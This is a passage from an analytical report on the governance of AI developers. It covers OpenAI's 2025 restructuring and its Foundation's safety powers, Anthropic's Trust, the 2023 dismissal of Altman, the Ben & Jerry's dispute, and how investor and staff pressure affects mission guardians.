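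Critics object that the arrangement makes the founders answerable to very few people. Four of the seven founders can decide a stockholder vote at a company whose products affect a large part of the world. Two of the seven are siblings who run the company and sit on its board. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on the founders is a similar gamble. If they made bad decisions or became too confident in their own judgment, ordinary investors could not vote them out. Popular AI says the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but that it also lets a small group decide how safe Claude should be and who may use it.

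Investors' loss of votes probably matters less for catastrophic risk than for ordinary mismanagement. In the invented example from the first section, investors gain from a release that leaves the public worse off, so giving them more votes would not obviously make the public safer. A greater danger is that the founders come to favor speed out of ambition, desire for money or fear of a rival. The Trust is supposed to stop them, but they influence who fills its fourth seat and may be able to overrule it with the help of people who work for them. Anthropic could strengthen the Trust without giving investors more power by letting it fill the seventh seat alone, or by requiring only the consent of directors independent of the founders.

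## How is OpenAI controlled since its 2025 restructuring?

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT. Both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. The Foundation has more power over OpenAI's board than the Long-Term Benefit Trust has over Anthropic's, but it is less independent than the Trust because most of the Foundation's directors also serve on the board they appoint.

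### From charity to company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation established it without stock, so nobody owned it or had a claim on its profits (OpenAI, 2017). In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the mission came before profit. The board dismissed Sam Altman under this arrangement in November 2023 and reinstated him days later.

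In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its nonprofit from its business. A PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC but have no more say than any other minority stockholder.

Former OpenAI employees and other advocates opposed the plan through a campaign called Not For Private Gain. The name comes from OpenAI's certificate, which says the nonprofit does not exist for "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued in April 2025 that control over how AGI is developed was central to the charity's purpose, and that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public and exceed the nonprofit's legal powers. A separate group of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step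 in.

OpenAI reversed course on May 5, 2025. Altman told employees that the nonprofit would stay in control and credited talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Fortune (2025) reported. But ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told Bonta that its critics' petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

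OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. It was under some pressure to finish because SoftBank, a large investor, had made part of its investment conditional on a restructuring.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Over the whole business | None beyond a minority stockholder's votes | Appoints the PBC's directors and can halt model releases |
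| Mission comes before profit | In every decision | In no decision | In safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control of the business | Almost none of the business | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |

### Class N stock

The Foundation's control comes from Class N stock, which only it holds. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, this stock gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or a material part of its assets, issue more Class N stock, or, with an exception for acquisitions, create new shares with voting rights in director elections.

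These rights do not depend on the Foundation's ordinary shares, which made up 26% of the company at the restructuring. The Foundation could sell all of them and still choose the whole board. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, members of a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, warn investors about this in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). They point out that the body in control has a legal duty to put its mission before the share price. The same arrangement could reassure the public, because a Foundation with no shares would have less reason to favor a profitable but dangerous release.

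For now, the Foundation has a large financial interest in OpenAI. Besides its shares, it has a warrant that gives it more stock if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that this could make the Foundation favor speed when caution would serve the public better.

Other stockholders can remove directors too, but only with a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the stock, and employees and other investors held 47%. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, it would need about 90% of the other votes to pass. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Investors could therefore remove a director who cared too little about profit, but they could hardly take over the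 board this way.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

When OpenAI restructured, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also became directors of the PBC. The eighth, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, attends the PBC's board meetings but cannot vote. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and advance the mission and commercial success together.

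The overlap weakens the Foundation's power to appoint and remove PBC directors. If the PBC's directors approved a reckless release, the Foundation directors who would have to dismiss them would be mostly the same people. As Foundation directors, they must serve the mission and the public, but as PBC directors, they must balance the mission against stockholders' interests in most decisions. The California terms require them to take annual training on the difference. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the roles separate. It says that if most of them were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over the board would be effectively meaningless.

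Both attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that each runs a company that buys significantly from OpenAI. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano, like Kolter, observes the PBC's board without voting. His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition but may not satisfy California's, because California's memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director, possibly meaning someone already on the board in 2025. However, a newcomer with Christiano's background is probably more independent than a director who had just left the PBC's board.

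If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve on OpenAI Group's board. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on Anthropic's board and cannot own its stock. They control fewer seats than the Foundation does, but they do not have to judge decisions they made as company directors.

### The power to stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and the PBC cannot move or abolish it. Under the agreed terms, the committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

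OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so the public cannot tell exactly how this works. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, a group of employees assesses each model and recommends safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether to release it. If every release also needs the committee's approval, a model cannot be released until the committee acts. If the committee instead has to step in to stop a release, the model will be released unless the committee learns of a problem in time and intervenes.

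Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee reviews models and that the company listens, although he did not say how long the delays lasted or what they cost.

The committee may lack the staff to look much further. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation also had no chief executive. It could easily get staff, since the agreed terms require the PBC to provide the staff, models and research that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

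Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see oversight as the Foundation's job. Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may have meant only that the Foundation does not do such research itself.

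### Safety decisions without regard to profit

The PBC's charter requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.

| | Ordinary balancing duty | OpenAI's rule for safety and security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockholders' lost profit | Directors must consider it | Directors may not consider it |
| Harm to outsiders | Directors must consider it but may give it little weight | Directors must consider it as far as it bears on the mission |
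| Source of the rule | Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law | The PBC's charter, as the attorneys general required |
| Who can enforce it | Stockholders above the ownership threshold | Attorneys general, and possibly stockholders |

In the earlier example, a six-month delay for extra testing costs the firm a net $1.5 billion and spares outsiders an expected $7.5 billion in harm, but users lose something by waiting for the model. An ordinary PBC's board that counted everyone's dollars equally would delay as long as users lost less than $6 billion. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the firm's $1.5 billion loss, so they would delay as long as users lost less than $7.5 billion.

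That is a small difference, but an ordinary PBC's board does not have to count everyone's dollars equally. It could count each dollar the stockholders lose as ten, so that their $1.5 billion loss counts as $15 billion, and release the model even if users would lose nothing by waiting. Section 365 would probably protect that decision, whereas OpenAI's rule forbids its board to reason this way.

The rule does not require caution, though. Directors could approve the same release by citing the earlier arguments about rivals and money for safety research. Both are arguments about the mission, and directors who wanted the profit might find them easy to believe. The rule is easiest to enforce against a board that records a financial reason, but well-advised directors would not record one.

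The rule's scope is also uncertain because, as Aguilar and Bracy point out, the charter does not define safety and security. A decision to release a powerful model surely falls under it. Dividing computing power between safety research and new products might too, and so might lobbying against a safety law, although Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. On matters the rule does not cover, OpenAI's directors have the same loose duty as those of any other PBC.

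Lawyers could also dispute whether the rule is valid. The agreed terms base the rule on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter change how a board exercises its authority. But section 365 requires the directors of every PBC to balance three interests, with no exception for safety. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a charter can replace that balancing for some decisions.

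### Why attorneys general have a say

Charities have no stockholders to sue their directors, and the people they serve are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue, so states give that role to their attorneys general. In OpenAI's case, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents beneficiaries whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies as "all of humanity". California's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

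This authority reaches the PBC through the Foundation. If the safety committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model because a delay would cost too much, an attorney general could act before anyone was hurt. She could sue the committee's members for breaching their duty to the charity. She could also challenge the Foundation's directors for keeping PBC directors who were undermining the mission.

No attorney general has this power over Anthropic, because it has no charitable parent and its Trust is probably not a charity. Attorneys general can enforce ordinary laws against the company, such as consumer protection laws, but only its stockholders can enforce the balancing duty.

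Jennings began reviewing OpenAI's plans in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to analyze them. Besides the rules on directors and safety, she and Bonta obtained terms that make OpenAI easier to supervise:

- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Other Delaware PBCs can keep their reports private.
- The PBC's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
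- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock. Bonta can hire experts to review such a deal and charge the Foundation.
- A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, although the PBC's own board decides who qualifies.

The PBC must also follow the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that is separate from its legal charter. In it, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain argues that it does not legally bind the company.

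The 21-day rule gives the attorneys general advance notice of a deal, but to stop it they would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. California can enforce the memorandum in San Francisco's Superior Court, and neither side can end the memorandum alone.

It is unclear how hard the attorneys general will press OpenAI. The California memorandum opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first term keeps the company's headquarters in the state. An elected official might hesitate to sue a large employer that could leave. Still, Aguilar and Bracy report that Bonta's office confirmed in 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, though they do not say what about.

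### What critics still object to

Some critics got much of what they wanted. In May 2025 the campaign Not For Private Gain objected that the revised plan would not, by default, create an enforceable obligation to put the mission first. Five months later the attorneys general secured such an obligation for safety and security. The campaign called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, because the nonprofit had given up control of everything else, including the right to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it.

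Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar at UCLA, also thinks the settlement protects the public better than the first plan would have. But she told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed, because it has to publish so little. She also worries about the shared directors, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI says the new structure lets it raise money and attract talent while keeping the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The Foundation's legal powers support part of that claim, because it appoints every OpenAI director, while Anthropic's Trust does not appoint all of Anthropic's. The claim is weaker if it depends on how independent the people using those powers are.

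Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it in its early years, asked a federal court to remove Altman and undo the conversion. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on May 18, 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It removed the most immediate threat to the restructuring and left the attorneys general's terms in place.

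### Is the new board more constrained than the old one?

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks OpenAI is scarcely controlled. He studies what he and Idan Reiter call mission guardians, people with the power to override investors for the sake of a company's mission. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He expects no drastic decisions soon, because Altman chose the current board. But he argues that a governance structure has to work for decades, and that later directors may be less friendly to the company.

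Fried worries mainly that guardians will go too far, harming investors and their own mission. Not For Private Gain and Aprill worry more that the guardians will do too little. Both concerns could prove justified at different times, because so much depends on who the directors are. A board close to Altman may rarely use its powers, while a more independent one could use them against the wishes of nearly every investor.

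The two-thirds vote lets investors remove the PBC's directors, but it supports Fried's view more than it undermines it. Investors cannot remove the Foundation's directors, who would choose the replacements. Before Anthropic's IPO, by contrast, a large enough supermajority of its stockholders could end the Trust, and Fried expected this threat to keep the trustees from going too far.

The directors face more legal limits than in 2023. They have to follow the attorneys general's terms and meet regularly with their offices. Because these limits push the directors toward the mission, the limits would do little to reassure an investor who feared an overcautious board.

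### Plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO on June 8, 2026, but said it had not chosen a date and that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In May, ten state attorneys general, led by Montana's, had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to examine OpenAI's filings carefully. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that they were concerned about Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. They wrote to protect state pension funds rather than to enforce the charity's mission, because those funds would probably have to buy the stock through index funds. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition asked the SEC to delay the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks of its governance.

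In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He gave the company's work on safety and alignment as the reason (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). In November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company expected to be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

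By December 1 OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors had shown less interest than it expected. Safety may well have been a real reason for the delay, but weak demand would also have made an earlier listing less attractive.

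OpenAI has not publicly proposed to end the Foundation's control. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no planned change that would require the 21-day notice, and OpenAI had not amended the PBC's charter since the restructuring. An IPO would not in itself remove the Class N stock. But if the company sold new shares, the Foundation would hold a smaller percentage of the ordinary shares, and investors could remove directors slightly more easily. For example, if the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 20%, removing a director against its wishes would take about 83% of the other votes instead of 90%.

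The Foundation's board could also give up the Class N stock after notifying Bonta. Most of the people making that decision would also be directors of the company about to go public. If OpenAI's structure prevented it from going public at a reasonable price, Fried would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. Investors' weak interest in the latest fundraising makes such a request somewhat more likely, although there is no evidence that the Foundation's control put them off.

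## What has happened when mission guardians defied investors?

Mission guardians have openly used their power to override investors in two well-known cases, and they lost both times. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried in 2021 to end a licensee's sales in Israeli-controlled territory.

### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

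In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit still had full legal control of its business and chose their own successors. Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit subsidiary but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", as Fried and Reiter recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026).

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outsiders. At noon on November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman in a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. In a public statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public. Brockman resigned in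 protest, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

By the next day, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company for OpenAI's staff, according to internal documents that California Insider describes. Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for Altman's return. On November 19 the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees it stood by its decision. Microsoft announced it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

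On November 20 about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The employees also had money at stake. According to press reports at the time, Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. Nobody knows how many signed to protect the sale and how many signed out of loyalty to Altman.

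During the standoff, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company collapse. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was a defensible view of a charity's purpose. But if the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while its former staff built the same technology at Microsoft.

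The board gave in on November 22. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo left, and two new ones joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### What the directors knew

The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. Stokel-Walker reports that the firm found a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its authority. It had acted quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company.

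Testimony in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI added detail about that breakdown. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he later signed the staff letter to try to save the company from destruction. Global News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies in trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports both accounts. Toner also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

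Murati's testimony makes it harder to separate trust from safety. Dupré reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) that, according to Murati, Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Directors who do not work at a company depend on its managers to tell them whether a model has passed its safety checks, so they cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust the chief executive's account.

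Altman denied trying to deceive the board and doubted that concern about his candor was its full reason for firing him. He also testified that the morning after the firing, the directors asked him to come back, according to the Daily Journal. If so, they were wavering two days before the staff letter, although they then hired Shear instead.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to share control with an independent board. Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finances and operations. The board would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, and could block uses of the trademark that threatened the brand. Nine of the eleven directors would choose their own successors, and only they could remove one another.

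For about 20 years the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors say, for example, that in 2008 their objections stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

The public conflict began over Avi Zinger, who had held the license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it beyond Israel's 1967 borders, including in West Bank settlements. In 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Zinger kept selling there because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022.

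The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added to the announcement a promise that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that this was not its position.

More than 30 US states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and a group of Republican senators called for an investigation. Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion. Gioino puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion.

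In June 2022 Unilever overrode the directors by settling a lawsuit that Zinger had brought. The settlement gave him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, so he no longer needed a license that the directors could refuse.

The directors sued, and Unilever settled in December 2022. It promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative and to pay $5 million to human rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever refused her first choices, and an arbitrator found that it had acted reasonably. The directors then sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking the donations and the board's statements about Israel.

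In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In January 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

### Why Fried and Reiter favor an investor override

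Most critics of mission guardians expect them to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also act so rashly that they hurt investors and defeat their own mission, a danger they call "Ben & Jerry's risk". Investors can judge ordinary directors by the company's profits and replace them. Nobody can measure a benefit to humanity in the same way, so a company cannot reward guardians for achieving it, and guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody else.

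Fried and Reiter think the directors' defiance backfired in both cases. The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end Zinger's sales but gave Unilever a reason to make his rights permanent. OpenAI's directors thought Altman could not be trusted, but he stayed and most of them left. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the company's more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies.

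Fried and Reiter know of only one other company, Anthropic, that combines outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. They exclude the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk because the charities that control them rely on the companies' profits for funding. The clothing company Patagonia has a purpose trust but no outside investors.

Their preferred safeguard is a stockholder override like the one Anthropic had before its IPO. Investors might never have to use it, because the threat of an override would deter decisions that nearly every investor strongly opposed while leaving trustees free to pursue the mission in smaller ways.

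Fried and Reiter accept that an override also makes guardians more likely to do too little. They say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians like OpenAI's, whom investors cannot remove. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The paper's account of Ben & Jerry's often relies on Unilever's court filings, so the directors might tell parts of it differently.

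### How much two failures prove

Mission guardians have failed publicly at two of three companies, a record that looks terrible when counted by company but better when counted by year. Ben & Jerry's had guardians for about 25 years, OpenAI has combined them with investors since 2019, and Anthropic has had its Trust since 2023, for a total of two public crises in about 35 years. Neither figure helps much in predicting how a fourth company would fare, and guardians' successes are harder to see, because a factory that stays open attracts little attention. Ordinary boards also handle dismissals badly, so a fair test would compare guardians with them.

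The losses to investors are uncertain too, although the license dispute surely cost Unilever something in lawsuits and bad publicity. Unilever released disappointing financial results around the time of the license announcement, and an article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in its stock links the drop to rising commodity costs. By Gioino's count, the states' pension funds sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings, which was less than 1% of a company worth about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but by then he had also failed in a bid for the drug company GSK's consumer health business.

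OpenAI's investors came close to losing everything, but by May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, about ten times its value in the share sale that the crisis had endangered. Fried and Reiter could fairly reply that investors did well only because the board backed down.

It is also unclear how far the guardians set back their own missions. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. He might have left OpenAI anyway. The Ben & Jerry's directors failed to stop the sales, but Unilever agreed in a 2023 amendment to their settlement to pay $2 million a year for the Palestinian almonds for at least ten years. Fried and Reiter treat this as money the directors extracted through their power to cause trouble. Someone who shared the directors' aims might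 see it as a partial success.

The directors may also have been removable, since Magnum forced them out by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter answer that the legality of that change is disputed, and that for more than four years everyone had acted as if the directors were secure.

The most important difference between the two companies is what their guardians exist to prevent. Ben & Jerry's directors could do only limited good because no decision about ice cream could cause a global catastrophe. In the first section's invented example, canceling the dangerous model leaves the firm and outsiders together $10 billion better off in expectation, about as much as Unilever's investors lost when its stock first fell. Even if Ben & Jerry's directors had caused all of that loss, one justified cancellation at an AI company could make up for it. An AI company's guardians can therefore be worth having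 even if they sometimes make expensive mistakes, as long as they are right often enough about the largest dangers.

### Investors lose even when the guardians are right

An override is useful if investors use it against bad decisions and leave good ones alone, but they may not. Suppose the guardians in the invented example cancel the model that would earn $10 billion and carries a 1% chance of disaster. Investors would lose the same earnings if the guardians canceled an equally profitable model that they wrongly believed to be dangerous, so investors have the same financial reason to override both decisions.

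| Model the guardians cancel | Effect on the firm | Effect on outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% chance of disaster | −$5 billion | +$15 billion |
| Harmless | −$10 billion | None |

Investors who care only about money would want to override both decisions, because they lose money on each. They lose less when the guardians are right, since the firm avoids part of the cost of a disaster, but the $15 billion benefit that justifies the first cancellation goes to other people.

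Fried and Reiter expect investors to hold back when humanity really is in danger, or at least to fear criticism and government intervention if they don't. That is plausible when the danger is obvious. But the chance of disaster in the example is 1%, and in practice experts would disagree about whether it was that high. Investors could sincerely believe that the guardians were being unreasonable, especially with billions of dollars at stake.

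If the threshold for an override is high, stockholders are unlikely to override the guardians over a six-month delay. But they might unite if the guardians shelved the company's best model for years, which a grave enough danger could require. An override is therefore most likely to block the precautions that cost stockholders the most, whether or not those precautions are justified.

Guardians must also be aware of an override for it to make them cautious. OpenAI's employees had an informal override in 2023, because they could leave together, but the directors did not expect them to use it. A voting threshold written into a company's documents would be harder to overlook. But Anthropic's override now appears to belong to its founders and employees, so it no longer gives outside investors the protection that Fried and Reiter had in mind.

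### A weak legal form or an unprepared board?

Altman said in 2024 that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Altman called this a governance failure in a podcast clip that Musk's lawyer played at the trial.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the board's defeat to the organization's structure, which left the board dependent on Microsoft and on employees with a stake in future profits. On this view, a wiser board would have faced the same pressure and might well have lost too.

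The board's conduct made that pressure much worse. It gave Microsoft, its most important partner, no time to prepare, and it chose an interim chief executive who soon joined the revolt. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. For days the board gave employees no examples to support its accusation, while Microsoft offered them jobs.

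Yet the directors had Sutskever's memo. If they had published its main points and Murati had said publicly what she later said under oath, some of the 700 employees might not have signed the letter. The directors may have had legal reasons to say little, but they could have prepared a fuller statement before acting. They could also have secured a successor's commitment and spoken privately to senior researchers and Microsoft. Altman could have learned of the plan from any of those conversations, so the board would have had to weigh the need for secrecy against the need for support.

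Poor preparation probably explains why the board lost in five days, but a better-prepared board might still have lost, because Microsoft could still have hired the staff and the employees would still have wanted to sell their shares. The legal form also had a weakness that preparation could only partly fix. McCauley testified that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but the structure needed its leaders to keep the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reports. The directors relied on the person they were supposed to oversee for much of their information about the company.

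Ben & Jerry's directors had a similar problem. They could refuse to renew a license, but Unilever's appointee ran the company and could change their announcement, and Unilever could give Zinger the rights he needed. In both cases the guardians had the legal power to make a decision but needed other people's cooperation to make it work. A board whose charter lets it dismiss a chief executive still cannot make 700 employees stay. Drawing on their own experience, Toner and McCauley called in *The Economist* in May 2024 for governments to regulate AI companies instead of trusting them to govern themselves.

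## Does the need for capital weaken these commitments?

Investors who cannot outvote a developer's board can still refuse to give the company more money, and the leading AI developers need a great deal of it. This gives investors influence over both OpenAI and Anthropic. One investor openly used it to hurry a change in OpenAI's legal structure. There is no public evidence that an investor has made either company release a model its directors thought too dangerous.

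### Pressure without votes

A company that spends more than it earns has to keep selling shares or borrowing, so its directors have to consider what would put off next year's investors, even if nobody threatens them. Investors can also attach conditions to money they have promised, such as withholding part of it until revenue reaches a target. Suppliers of chips or computing power can write similar conditions into their contracts, and can stop serving a customer that falls behind on payments. Employees paid partly in shares lose money if a long delay lowers the shares' value, and they can leave for a rival.

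A stock market listing gives a company a public share price. A fall in that price takes no money from the company because, as Zinner points out about Anthropic's first days of trading, those trades are between investors. But the company then has to sell more shares to raise the same amount. At $83 a share, Anthropic could raise $50 billion by selling about 600 million shares. At half that price, it would have to sell about 1.2 billion, and its existing owners would give up nearly twice as much of the company.

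### Amoral drift through staff and suppliers

Hart and Zingales developed their theory of amoral drift for companies with many small stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts it to private AI developers, whose shares belong mostly to founders, early investors, employees and large technology companies. The chapter is mainly concerned with "superstakeholders", its term for people and firms that own a large stake in future profits and also provide something the developer can't do without.

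An employee who earns only a salary usually wants a stable company, since she could lose her job if a gamble failed and would gain little if it succeeded. A supplier waiting for payment wants stability too. Shares give both of them a reason to prefer bigger risks, because shareholders gain when a gamble succeeds. Young companies pay in shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. AI developers depend on scarce engineers and huge amounts of computing power, so they give shares to the people who could cripple them by leaving. The engineers also have little to fear from a failed gamble, because other companies are eager to hire them.

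The chapter concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary stockholders, who were the smaller threat, but left the boards exposed to staff and suppliers. Its evidence is the revolt by OpenAI's staff and Microsoft in November 2023. The crisis had endangered an employee share sale, which closed three months later and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Altman had also told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed".

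These facts show that staff and a supplier, both with money at stake, could defeat the board, but not that either wanted a more dangerous product. The dispute was about who should run the company, and no model release depended on it. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI.

One of the two remedies the chapter considers is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Somebody would have to measure safety, and according to the chapter, an outside referee like Anthropic's Trust would be more trustworthy than a board that might itself drift from the company's commitments. Such awards also usually pay out after three years, but some dangers could take much longer to appear.

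The other remedy is to pay staff and suppliers in cash, which the company would raise through unusual kinds of debt. The company might not have to repay one kind if it met its social goals. Another would carry low interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would shrink everyone else's stake. Finding enough lenders willing to accept such terms would be difficult. The chapter ends by advising citizens who think AI seriously threatens society not to rely on companies' private arrangements.

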